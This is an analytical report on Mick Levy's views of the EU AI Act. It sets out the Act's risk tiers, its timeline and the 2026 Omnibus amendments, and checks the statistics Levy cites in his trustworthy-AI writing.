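# Mick Levy's views on AI regulation and the European AI Act

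## Who is Mick Levy, and what does the AI Act require?

Mick Levy is Strategy and Innovation Director at Orange Business, the French telecoms group Orange's division for business customers. He also co-hosts Trench Tech, a French podcast about the ethics of technology. Much of his recent writing is about how companies should use generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code.

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy obligations on some others and leaves most alone. Levy advises companies that have to comply with the Act, and he supports it.

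### From company data to AI

Levy's public work began with data. Orange Business credits him with 20 years of experience in getting value out of company data, and lists sixteen pieces under his name. The early ones are about "Big Data", a fashionable 2010s term for very large data sets. Later ones cover careers in data and organising data in large firms, and four deal with generative AI. Judging by their titles and summaries, only two of the sixteen are mainly about rules or ethics. One is a one-minute video on the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Levy presented as a hot topic for 2017, the year before it applied. The other, his fullest statement on the AI Act, is an article on "trustworthy AI", his term for AI that respects data protection, fairness, transparency and accountability.

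The GDPR video is only weak evidence. Its title presents it as a way for companies to "understand and take action", which suggests that Levy treated a European law as a practical task for companies well before anyone proposed an AI Act. It doesn't show whether he thought the GDPR was a good law.

His book *Sortez vos données du frigo* ("Take your data out of the fridge") is more useful. The fridges are company databases where information sits unused. Its publisher, Dunod, presents it as a manifesto for the "intensive and responsible" use of data, with 101 uses and ten detailed company cases. One chapter covers whether data, AI and ethics can go together, and one of the book's stated questions is how to build trustworthy algorithms. Laura Sibony, a writer who reviewed Levy's newer book, dates *Sortez vos données du frigo* to 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so Levy did not pick up the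 theme of trust in response to the chatbot boom. But no chapter title mentions regulation, and Levy's interest in ethical algorithms doesn't show what he thinks the law should require.

The newer book is *iA MANiA*, 285 pages on how companies can turn AI into lasting value, again with 101 uses. According to its cover, 88% of companies say they use AI, and 6% get measurable value from it. Sibony explains that Levy writes "iA" with a small i throughout to demystify the technology and avoid giving it human qualities. Her review is warm, and she is a columnist on Levy's podcast. She discusses the book's treatment of strategy and ethics but doesn't mention the AI Act.

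### Trench Tech and the problem of attribution

Levy co-founded Trench Tech, a self-described talk show of "critical minds for ethical tech", and presents it with Cyrille Chaudoit. The credits for a debate recorded in November 2024 list a third host, Thibaut Le Masne, but by March 2025 they listed only Chaudoit and Levy as hosts. The show also has regular columnists, each with a named slot, and the credits for an episode recorded in September 2025 list eight of them.

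The podcast database Rephonic listed 273 episodes of *Trench Tech* in early 2026, with two released each week. The episodes contain less of Levy's opinion than their number suggests, because the feed includes short extracts and single columns as well as full conversations, and in the full conversations the guests are there to make the case.

The November 2024 debate, on whether AI steadies or unsettles the world, shows that the hosts don't necessarily agree with their guests. Three guests each had about four minutes to pitch their position, and two rounds of argument followed, with the columnists in between. The hosts could not have agreed with both Fatie Toko, who had written a book asking whether tech could save the world, and the philosopher Marius Bertolucci, who had written one about humans diminished by AI.

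Episode descriptions can also make guests' views look like Levy's, in a less obvious way. The September 2025 episode featured two journalists, Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, who argue that a "technofascism" is taking shape in the United States. In the description, "we" dissect how Donald Trump's second term and the power of technology companies form a single project, so a careless reader could attribute this thesis to Levy. The columns raise the same difficulty. Gérald Holubowicz used his slot to accuse Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of "structural violence" against democracies. The accusation went out under the programme's name, but the view was Holubowicz's.

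A statement counts as Levy's view if he wrote or said it in his own voice. A signed article is the best evidence, because he put his name to the whole argument and a reader can check the context, though an article on his employer's site also serves a commercial purpose. Some of his pieces for Orange Business are interviews, in which only the answers are his. A quotation in a company paper is weaker evidence because, although the words may be exact, somebody else chose them and decided what to leave out. Talks are good evidence where a recording or transcript exists, but much weaker where only an organiser's summary survives. Statements Levy makes as host on the podcast count, but his questions usually don't, because interviewers often raise objections they don't share.

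Levy has spent years co-hosting a programme on ethical technology, so he presumably thinks the subject is important. But the programme's choice of topics and guests doesn't show his position on any article of the AI Act.

### What the Act requires

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, and the same technique can face very different rules depending on what somebody does with it. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page, an official introduction to the law, sets out four risk tiers:

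- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses outright. Social scoring, the rating of people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment, is one.
- **High risk.** These uses are legal but carry strict conditions. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty here is openness: people talking to a chatbot should know that it is a machine.
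- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no rules for these uses, which include spam filters.

The European Commission, which proposed the law and shares in enforcing it, says that the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU fall into the minimal tier. The Act therefore changes nothing for most systems, though it is sometimes described as a regulation of AI in general.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must assess its risks and plan how to reduce them. The data behind the system must be good enough to limit discriminatory results. The system must keep logs so that people can trace how it reached a result, and it must come with detailed technical documentation for the authorities and clear information for the customer. The Act also requires human oversight, accuracy and protection against cyberattacks.

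The Act assigns these obligations separately to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Law firms often call them developers and users, as in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which is accurate enough for most purposes.

In the CV-sorting example, the firm that builds and sells the software is the provider, and most of the duties above fall on it. The retailer that buys the software to screen applicants is the deployer, and it must ensure that a human oversees the system and monitor how it works in practice. The provider must also keep monitoring the product after the sale, and both must report serious incidents. A company that builds a high-risk tool for its own staff can be both provider and deployer. This distinction matters for reading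 Levy because a business that buys AI tools from others will usually be a deployer under the Act, with fewer duties than the debate about "regulating AI" might suggest.

General-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, don't fit neatly into the four tiers because their developers cannot know in advance whether a customer will use them to write birthday cards or to rank job applicants. The Act therefore gives providers of these models their own duties, chiefly on transparency and copyright, such as publishing a summary of the data they used for training. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it could pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. These duties apply to the model itself, and a product built on it can still be high-risk, depending on its use.

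Companies that break the rules face fines. The Council describes these as a share of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, with proportionate treatment for small firms.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) set out the four tiers on 21 April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, agreed its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023. The two institutions reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of what the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls "marathon" talks. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May. Lawmakers added the separate duties for general-purpose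 models after the 2021 proposal.

The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and ChatGPT was released during that time. This could be read as evidence that law is too slow for the technology, or that lawmakers can adapt a bill before it passes, but the timing alone doesn't settle which.

### The 2026 amendments

Most of the Act, including the rules for most high-risk uses, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, as first published, ended with full application on 2 August 2027.

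That plan changed after the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. An "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once, and this one was part of a wider campaign to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. The Commission argued for delay so that companies would have the tools they need to comply, such as technical standards, before the high-risk rules take effect.

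Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on the amendments on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. According to the official database EUR-Lex, the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 was signed on 8 July. The law firm Cooley reports that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply six days later.

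The European Commission's updated *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is as follows. The right-hand column compares it with the Act as first passed.

| Date | What applies | Change made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duties on AI literacy | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement | Extra time for some existing systems |
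| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time | New |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | One year later |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and border control | 16 months later |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys | One year later |

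In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. The Council's chronology gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the sandboxes, but the Council's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives August, as the Commission does. The "extra time" applies to generative AI systems already on the market before August 2026. Their providers had until 2 December to make sure the output is identifiable as AI-generated.

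The Omnibus loosened parts of the Act and strengthened others. It postponed the most demanding part and extended some simplified requirements from small firms to somewhat larger ones. It also exempted machinery from the Act's direct application, leaving the Commission to write AI safety requirements under the machinery rules. But it added a ninth ban, aimed at "nudification" apps, and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, more power over systems built on general-purpose models. During the negotiations, lawmakers also restored a duty that the Commission had proposed to drop, so providers who consider their system exempt from the high-risk category must still register it in an EU database.

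A second bill with a similar name, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. It was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted.

In early December 2026, the Act is partly in operation. All nine bans apply, the newest since 2 December, and so do the transparency rules. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. The high-risk rules, which are the most demanding for an ordinary company that builds or buys AI for hiring or lending, will not apply for another year.

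## Why does Levy support the AI Act, and what does Levy ask of companies?

Levy supports the AI Act because he thinks it gives companies a foundation for building more trustworthy AI. He argues that the French distrust AI, partly for good reasons. He makes this case in *How can we deploy trustworthy AI?*, which is dated 6 June 2024 and was updated in August 2025, but describes the Act as it stood in mid-2023. He probably wrote it in French first, since the English page still has some French captions.

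### Ethics as what people find acceptable

Levy calls disinformation, the homogenisation of thought and the social effects of click work central to the debate about generative AI, but he leaves them aside to concentrate on what a business should think about before deploying it. He argues that ethics can't be a fixed set of rules because it depends on culture, profession and field. Instead, he wants companies to ask where each group of people exposed to the system would find AI acceptable, under what conditions and with what safeguards.

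Levy's test of acceptability fits a little awkwardly with support for a law, which is a fixed set of rules, although both the test and the Act judge uses of AI more than techniques. The two can give different answers. A company could legally put a chatbot on a helpline for bereaved customers, as long as callers know that it is a machine, but the callers might still find it unacceptable. Conversely, job applicants may accept a biased screening tool because they can't see the bias. Acceptability alone would not protect them, which is a good reason for Levy to want a legal minimum as well.

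### The evidence on distrust

Levy writes that only 31% of French people trust AI, compared with 75% in India, that 53% see a significant risk to data security, and that half see a major problem for copyright. He gives no source for these figures. He also writes that 68% of French people worry about generative AI, citing *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023), an Ifop poll for the consultancy Talan. Ifop questioned 1,008 adults online in early May 2023. Levy reports the result correctly, though the 68% combines 29% who had many fears with 39% who had a few.

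He also cites a 26-fold rise in AI incidents and controversies, from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021, according to the AIAAIC database. That probably overstates how much more harmful AI became, because the count can also rise when more AI is in use, journalists take more interest in it, or more people submit cases. The data also end in 2021, so they don't cover ChatGPT, Levy's main example.

Even if all these figures are right, they would show that people distrust AI, not that rules would reassure them. Ifop's finding that 68% of respondents wanted states to impose binding rules on generative AI would support Levy's case better, but he doesn't use it. Support was higher among people who had fears (79%) than among people who had none (44%).

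It is harder to say whether rules then make them less worried. Ifop asked new samples the question about fears in later years, and *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2025) reports 79% for March 2024 and 76% for March 2025. The Act entered into force between those two polls, but the drop is within the margin of error, and by March 2025 only the first bans and the provisions on AI literacy applied. It is too early for this kind of evidence to support or weaken Levy's view.

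### The 68% of employees

Levy opens the article with another 68% figure, writing that this share of employees use ChatGPT at work without their employer's knowledge, and that "more than two out of three companies" are therefore unintentionally sharing personal or confidential data with a public application. The first claim misreports a survey, and the second would not follow even if the first were true.

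*Artificial Intelligence: From promise to value* (2025), an Orange Business paper to which Levy contributed, gives a more careful version, that 68% of employees *who use generative AI at work* do so without telling their manager. The paper attributes this figure to Ifop, and it matches the May 2023 poll. In that poll, 7% of the sample, or about 70 people, used generative AI for work. About 54 of them had a superior, and about 37 of those had not told their superior, which is under 4% of all the adults polled. With so few respondents, the margin of error on the 68% is about 12 points in either direction.

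The figure may instead come from an early 2023 survey by Fishbowl, a San Francisco social network for professionals. According to SHRM's *AI in Workplace Is Like the Wild West* (2023), only 32% of the 5,067 respondents who used AI at work did so with their boss's knowledge, which again leaves 68%. Tech.co's *68% of ChatGPT Users Admit Hiding It From Their Boss* adds that these 5,067 were 43% of all respondents, so the secret users were about 29% of the total. Levy mentions ChatGPT, which is closer to the Fishbowl headlines, but he cites Ifop elsewhere in the article and his employer credits Ifop for this figure. Ifop is therefore the more likely source, though neither survey supports "68 percent of employees".

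Neither percentage of employees can be converted into a share of companies, because that depends on how the secret users are distributed. One secret user is enough to expose a company, so nearly every large firm could have a problem if these users are spread evenly, but most could be safe if they cluster in a few firms. Also, someone who hides ChatGPT from a manager may only be asking it for an Excel formula, which reveals nothing confidential.

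The number is also out of date. The share who had not told their superior fell to 51% in March 2024 and 49% in March 2025, when Ifop repeated the question. But the newer data make Levy's underlying worry more serious, because far more people now use generative AI for work (17% of the sample in 2025). Secret users grew from under 4% of French adults to just over 6%, even though a smaller share of users kept it secret. Only 15% of those who used it for work said that their company encouraged this and had trained them. An unsigned company page, Orange Business' *Shadow AI, sovereignty, trust* (2025), puts the share of French employees using unapproved AI tools at between 18% and 50%, and such a wide range suggests that nobody has measured it well.

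### Must companies classify all their AI uses?

Levy compares the Act to the GDPR, seeing both as examples of Europe taking the lead. He writes that the Act will require companies to classify all their AI use cases by "ethical risk", from minimal to unacceptable, and take measures appropriate to the risk. He tells them to start immediately with a full inventory.

This is good advice, but it overstates the law. No article of the Act requires every company to sort all its AI uses into four tiers. A company's duties depend on its role and how the AI is used, and a firm that uses AI only to filter spam does not have to file a classification. The closest requirement applies to providers, who must register a system if they think it is exempt from a high-risk category. The tiers also concern safety and fundamental rights, which are narrower than Levy's definition of ethics.

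Still, a company can't meet its duties for high-risk systems without knowing whether it has any. Luc Barnaud, chief data and AI officer at the French banking group BPCE, says in the 2025 Orange Business paper that the bank is finishing an inventory of all its systems and will then apply the obligations for each category. Some lawyers also agree with Levy on the legal point. The law firm CMS's *La « charte IA »* describes mapping a company's AI uses as necessary and mandatory under the Act. The safest reading is that most large companies need an inventory to comply, though the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

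Levy also says that China relies heavily on facial recognition and social scoring, while Europe is "drawing a clear line". The line is clear for social scoring, which the Act bans, but less clear for facial recognition. In *L'AI Act*, the essayist Jacquemelle (2023) listed real-time biometric identification among the uses that the draft would ban "with exceptions", and the final Act keeps exceptions for the police. Comparing Europe with China also makes Levy's argument easier. Business critics of the Act mostly compare Europe with the United States, a comparison that raises worries about lost productivity rather than surveillance.

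### Fairness, transparency and accountability

Levy then turns to three problems that he thinks arise from machine learning itself.

On fairness, Levy cites the American start-up Textio, which tested ChatGPT on 167 drafts of job postings and found biases of age, gender and ethnicity. He attributes such bias to training data that lack diversity. He wants statistical tests of the data and a wider mix of people developing AI. The Act also requires good data for high-risk systems, but has no rule on who should be on the development team.

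Levy's first rule on transparency is that people must always know when they are dealing with an AI, which is close to the Act's main duty for limited-risk systems. He also wants companies to be able to explain how a system reaches its conclusions, and suggests showing the sources behind each answer. Sources help a reader check a chatbot's facts, but listing them doesn't explain as much as he implies, because the reader still can't tell why the model chose them or how it weighed them. For example, a screening tool could highlight the lines of a CV that it used without explaining how it ranked the candidate.

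Levy holds that a company remains "fully responsible" for the AI it deploys, including in law. As a moral position, this stops managers from blaming the software, but it oversimplifies the Act, which divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer.

### The twelve actions, applied to job applicants

The article ends with twelve actions, six for data scientists and other AI professionals and six for the company as a whole. Applying them to one case shows how far they go beyond the law.

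A retailer that buys software to screen job applicants is the deployer of a high-risk system. The exemption for minor tasks doesn't cover a tool that ranks people by their profiles. Besides human oversight, monitoring and incident reports, Article 26 of the Act requires the retailer to follow the provider's instructions, choose overseers with the right training and authority, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is helping to decide about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These duties start on 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants depend mainly on discrimination law and the GDPR, which already restricts fully automated decisions this significant.

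| Levy's action | For | What the Act requires of the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Build ethics in from the start | AI professionals | Nothing directly; the provider must manage risks |
| Check that training data are representative and inclusive | AI professionals | Only for data that the retailer feeds in |
| Test algorithms against ethical criteria | AI professionals | Nothing directly; the provider must test the system |
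| Audit running systems regularly for ethics | AI professionals | Monitoring, but no ethical audit |
| Use frugal AI, which needs less data and energy | AI professionals | Nothing |
| Commit to a code such as the Data Scientist's Hippocratic Oath | AI professionals | Nothing |
| Comply with the GDPR and the AI Act | Company | Compliance with the Act; the GDPR applies separately |
| Appoint a Chief Ethics Officer | Company | Nothing |
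| Establish a trust and ethics charter | Company | Nothing |
| Raise awareness of AI's risks | Company | Competent, trained overseers |
| Be transparent with users about AI | Company | Notice to applicants |
| Keep the ability to take back control | Company | Human oversight |

Much of the list is therefore voluntary for this retailer. The ethics officer and the charter are the most visible extras, but a company could have both and still run a biased tool. Regular audits look more valuable. A recruiter who checks one CV at a time will rarely notice that the software turns down older applicants more often, because the pattern only appears across hundreds of decisions. However, Levy doesn't explain how to run such an audit, including how to measure fairness, when to withdraw a system or who decides.

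The list also works best for companies that build their own AI, though Levy doesn't distinguish them from companies that buy it. A retailer that buys a finished product usually can't inspect the training data, let alone build ethics into the design. It would have to turn those actions into questions for the supplier or conditions in the contract.

His environmental advice is more concrete. He recommends adapting existing models instead of training new ones, so that the energy used to train a large general model is spread over millions of uses. The Act doesn't require this of the retailer, so this is one of the areas where Levy wants more from companies than European lawmakers do.

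### The competitiveness objection

The best-known attack on the Act, the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, came on 30 June 2023, about two weeks after the European Parliament adopted the position that Levy's article describes. Its signatories argued that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty without effectively dealing with the challenges of AI. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, counted more than 150 signatories, including the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Toh, reporting for CNN, put the number above 160.

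The signatories objected above all to how Parliament's draft treated generative AI. It would have heavily regulated the underlying models, however they were used. In the letter, quoted in Capacity Media's *150 execs push back against impending EU AI Act*, they warned that this would lead to "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. Arthur Mensch, founder of the French AI company Mistral, had made a similar complaint that summer at the VivaTech trade fair, and Jacquemelle reports that President Emmanuel Macron, on stage with him, agreed.

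This is all consistent with Levy's claim that AI needs trust. Another industry appeal, the *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023), backed the Act's aim of promoting trust and innovation while asking for proportionate rules. The disagreement is about whether the gain in trust is worth the cost of compliance, and the article estimates neither.

The critics' numbers are not much better. In November 2023 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an official target of 75% for 2030, and that the EU had produced barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth over a billion dollars). But the Act was not yet law, so its obligations can't have caused the gap, although fear of them might have added to it. In September 2024 Meta coordinated another letter, with Ericsson, SAP, Spotify and 56 other companies. PYMNTS's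 *Meta, Ericsson Lead Industry Push for Cohesive AI Rules in Europe* (2024) summarises the companies' warning that fragmented and slow regulation could leave Europe behind. They were partly asking for more consistent rules, which a supporter of the Act could also want.

The critics' strongest recent point is that EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, after the Commission argued that companies lacked the tools to comply. The postponement shows that complaints about readiness influenced EU policymakers, but it doesn't measure any loss of competitiveness. Rights and consumer groups opposed the change. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, the signatories objected to the substance of the change and the procedure behind it, and argued that the Commission had gone far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make.

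Polling offers at most weak support for Levy's position. Ifop reports that in 2025, 67% of people who used generative AI had fears about it, compared with 81% of those who never used it. This may be because trust encourages use or because use reduces fear. But the share of French adults using generative AI rose from 16% in 2023 to 39% in 2025 while fears stayed high, so distrust has not prevented rapid adoption. This weakens the business case for trust, though not the ethical case.

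Levy doesn't answer the competitiveness objection in the article, and none of his quotations in the 2025 Orange Business paper concern the AI Act. The nearest thing to a reply in the paper comes from a client, Antoine Carette, chief data officer of the Île-de-France Region, who calls regulation "a driver" because it gives his team a framework for assessing each project's risks. Barnaud also notes that existing rules already made his bank review its models for sensitive decisions such as credit approval. The Act may add only modest costs for organisations like these, a public authority and a large bank, but Mensch was worried about start-ups.

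## What has Levy said since 2022 about innovation, sovereignty and the pace of rules?

Levy himself has said little since 2022 about innovation, sovereignty or the pace of rules. He made his clearest statement about balancing regulation against innovation in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Since then he has endorsed the AI Act and remarked on how fast AI is spreading, without saying whether the law can keep up. No direct statement by him has turned up on technological sovereignty, the ability of a country or Europe to control the technology it depends on, although his employer sells it and his podcast covers it.

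### Before ChatGPT

Levy set out his early position in *Artificial Intelligence in 7 key points* (2017), a conversation with Jean-Luc Raffaëlli, an IT architect at the French postal group La Poste. The GDPR would apply about nine months later. Levy said it governed the processing of personal data but barely touched on what AI could do with that data. He said only Article 22, on automated decisions and profiling, dealt with AI directly.

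Levy was right about the gap, but he slightly undercounted the relevant articles, since Articles 13 to 15 also require companies to tell people about the logic behind automated decisions. Still, the GDPR never mentions AI by name, and Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a system that advised a person could largely fall outside it.

Levy then said that AI regulation had to protect citizens, and even humanity, from unethical uses and from the risk that the technology would overtake us, "without stifling creativity, competitiveness and the major progress made possible by AI". He said that this was not simple but did not elaborate. Almost everyone in the later debate could agree with that aim, including the executives who attacked the draft Act in 2023. Neither this statement nor his GDPR video from the same period shows which side Levy would favour when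 protection and competitiveness conflict.

In March 2021, the month before the Commission proposed the Act, Levy's employer published a long paper, Orange Business' *Intelligence Artificielle* (2021). One page discusses whether anyone can, or should, regulate AI. It quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, and Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, an adviser to the association Hub France IA, who wanted Europe to set the main principles and define what is allowed. The page ends with Luc Julia, co-creator of Apple's assistant Siri, who thought AI too vast to regulate easily and preferred education. Levy's quotation, much earlier in the paper, only defines AI, as four skills that people give to machines: perception, interaction, analysis and learning.

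The paper lists six actions for ethical AI, and five of them reappear in Levy's later twelve: the ethics officer, ethics by design, regular audits, a code or charter, and the ability to take back control. The list is unattributed, so Levy may have written it or taken it from someone else. A good part of the advice he later attached to the AI Act is therefore older than the Commission's proposal.

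The paper also complains that a company can test whether its AI discriminates by sex, but not by religion or ethnicity, because the GDPR forbids it to collect such sensitive data. This overstates the ban, since the GDPR allows exceptions such as explicit consent, but the difficulty was real. The AI Act, passed in 2024, made a narrow exception for detecting bias in high-risk systems, so lawmakers took about three years to deal with at least part of a problem companies had noticed. When Levy later advised testing algorithms for bias, he didn't mention the problem or the exception.

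### An article overtaken by the law

The trustworthy AI article is a good test of whether advice about AI can keep pace with the law, and it does badly.

Although the English page is marked as updated on 20 August 2025, the latest legal step it mentions is the European Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023. Levy presents that vote as approval of the planned regulation, but Parliament had only adopted its negotiating position. The legal account was already out of date when the page first appeared on 6 June 2024. Parliament and the Council had both approved the final text by then, and the finished regulation is dated 13 June 2024, as the law firm Gide notes in *Intelligence Artificielle* (2024).

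Levy probably wrote the text in 2023, and nobody revised the legal part. He mentions Google's chatbot Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, and refers to the text as "this section", as if it came from a longer document. The update mark is weak evidence of revision, because the 2017 conversation has one too, from July 2025, yet still presents France's launch of a national study of AI as news. The conversation also uses the name Orange Business for Levy's employer, a brand that dates from 2023, so that update may have been little more than a change of name.

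A company that relied on the article in August 2025 would not have learned that the Act's first bans had applied since February, and fines for breaking them since 2 August. Levy names the "unacceptable" tier but doesn't list what belongs in it, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, which is banned except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre could use such a tool to monitor its agents' voices, find that it passed Levy's test of acceptability because the staff didn't mind, and still be breaking the law. The article also leaves out the duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, though following Levy's advice to raise awareness would have partly met it.

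The article also omits the duties for general-purpose AI models, which had applied for eighteen days by the date of the update and which the law firm Skadden (2025) had flagged in July. These duties fall on companies such as OpenAI and Google, so most of Levy's readers could ignore them without breaking the law. But the duties are useful to companies that build AI systems on these models, because providers must give those companies documentation about what the models can and can't do. Levy recommends building on existing models, so many of his readers would be entitled to this documentation.

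Those readers usually don't become a model's legal provider by adapting it. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than an ordinary company would use.

Because of the omission, Levy even misses some support for his own views. The Act requires model providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, a subject he cares about. This information is for the authorities, and customers have no general right to see it.

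His advice that companies start an inventory of their AI uses at once aged better, because an inventory begun in 2023 would have been useful under every later version of the timetable. More precise advice can go out of date faster. In the same July 2025 update, Skadden reported that the Commission had confirmed there would be no delay and that the high-risk rules would follow in August 2026. Four months later the Commission proposed to postpone them. But Skadden's note was right when it appeared and showed its date, whereas the update mark on Levy's page makes an old account look current.

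Neither Levy nor his employer kept his main public statement on the Act up to date. The company's web editors may have handled the page, so this doesn't show that Levy was unaware of the later law in 2025.

Levy's emphasis also shifted between 2017 and this article. He no longer mentions competitiveness, which he had wanted regulation to protect, or the risk of the technology overtaking us. Instead he complains of "irrational fears fuelled by science fiction", which he thinks get mixed up with serious questions of ethics and law. He may not have changed his mind. He doesn't say which fears are irrational, he still wants companies to be able to take back control from AI, and it is natural to leave the costs of regulation out of an article about building trust.

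### Speed, voices, agents and energy

Levy's quotations in the 2025 Orange Business paper probably date from around the start of that year, because the paper describes the Act's first bans as still to come. He says that no technology has ever spread so fast among both the public and businesses. The paper supports this with ChatGPT's growth to 1 million users in five days, 100 million in two months and more than 300 million by early 2025. These figures are good evidence for his claim about the public, but they are weak evidence about businesses because opening a free website doesn't change how a company works. The paper also acknowledges that many firms have yet to get beyond tests and small pilots.

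Levy doesn't conclude that law can't keep up with AI, though people who argue this usually cite its fast adoption. Another of his remarks in the paper counts against that argument. He dates the start of the AI revolution to 20 years ago, when pioneering companies began to build algorithms into their core processes. Much of what the Act treats as high-risk is this older kind of AI, such as software that scores loan applicants. If Levy's chronology is right, lawmakers were late to regulate these uses, which companies had adopted years before ChatGPT. Levy doesn't say whether he thinks so. He hasn't clearly stated a view on the pace of rules, so there is no evidence that his view has changed.

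Levy's only remark about rights in the paper is that synthetic voices are astonishingly realistic, "although sometimes at the expense of intellectual property rights". The trustworthy AI article mentioned copyright only as a worry for half of French people. Here Levy himself says that the harm happens, a small change of emphasis, but he gives no example and doesn't ask for a new rule.

The AI Act would help only a little with this problem. Its transparency and copyright duties don't give actors the right to stop a company from imitating their voices. Actors would have to rely on other law, such as the protection French courts give to a person's voice.

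Levy also predicts that multimodality (AI that handles voice, images and video as well as text) and agents (systems that carry out whole tasks) will dominate executives' agendas. The paper describes a person setting a goal and an "orchestration" AI dividing the work among other systems. It adds that this future could arrive "quite soon", but doesn't attribute that line to Levy or anyone else. His prediction about agents proved right at least at his own company, Orange Business, whose articles and press reviews regularly covered them by 2026.

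Agents make it harder to follow Levy's earlier advice to keep an inventory of AI uses, which works well when each tool has one job. If a company asks an agent to fill a vacancy, the agent might search for candidates, rank them and write to the best three. The ranking could be a high-risk use even if the company had listed the agent as an office assistant. The Act has a similar difficulty, because it classifies many systems by the purpose their provider intends. This is probably the most concrete example of how the technology Levy describes could outpace the rules he supports, and he doesn't discuss it in the paper.

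Levy's interest in the environment has grown. The subject doesn't come up in the 2017 conversation. In the trustworthy AI article, he asks companies to use frugal AI. In the 2025 paper, he expects environmental impact to become a central topic and wants it "at the heart of organizations' AI strategies". He addresses both requests to companies and proposes no environmental law.

There is less evidence from his talks. Acquia's *The AI Revolution* (2025) summarises a talk he gave at its Engage Paris 2025 event. He spoke about ChatGPT's growth, Google's AI-generated answers and what they mean for businesses, but the summary doesn't mention regulation. It says he presented a strategy called "Lycos", which is probably a garbled version of another term, since Lycos was a 1990s search engine.

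No statement by Levy from 2026 has turned up. He gives talks and co-hosts a podcast, so he has probably discussed the subject without leaving a written record.

### Sovereignty and what Orange sells

Several Trench Tech episodes are about who controls technology. The title of one extract, featuring Emma Ghariani, is a question about whether France really has a plan to deal with the American technology giants. In the episode on "technofascism", Hadjadji and Tesquet discuss how the American model could spread to Europe and what governments and citizens could do to slow it.

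Trench Tech's *Algorithmes publics*, an extract recorded in April 2025, is the most relevant to regulation. The guest, Soizic Pénicaud, worked for the French government's data unit and later co-founded an observatory of public algorithms. According to the description, French authorities increasingly use algorithms to monitor people and make decisions about them, without meeting their legal duties of transparency. The problem it describes is a failure to follow existing law, rather than law lagging behind technology.

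Levy is credited on the last two episodes, but the same credit runs routinely, even under short extracts, so it doesn't establish that he spoke in a particular conversation. The descriptions don't quote him, so the episodes are evidence only of which subjects were chosen.

His own writing offers only hints about sovereignty, too few to establish a view or a change of view. In 2017 he asked how companies would protect their know-how and confidential information from AI. Raffaëlli went further, warning about intrusive proprietary systems and a retreat from open-source software, but Levy closed the conversation without responding to this. The two existing models he names in the trustworthy AI article, GPT and Bard, are both American, and he doesn't mention the dependence that building on them could create. None of the sixteen pieces that Orange Business lists under his name has sovereignty as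 its stated subject.

Orange Business talks about sovereignty much more than Levy does, and it has a commercial reason to. The Île-de-France Region develops all its AI applications on the company's cloud service, Cloud Avenue, and uses models from the French company LightOn. Blackman's *We have some muscle* describes another product, Live Intelligence, which combines open-source tools, several leading AI models and sovereign cloud hosting. The executive who presented that strategy was Miguel Alvarez, the company's head of AI, not Levy. The company's website also has an article called *Europe and Its Fight for Digital Sovereignty*, but it is listed without an author and isn't among Levy's listed pieces.

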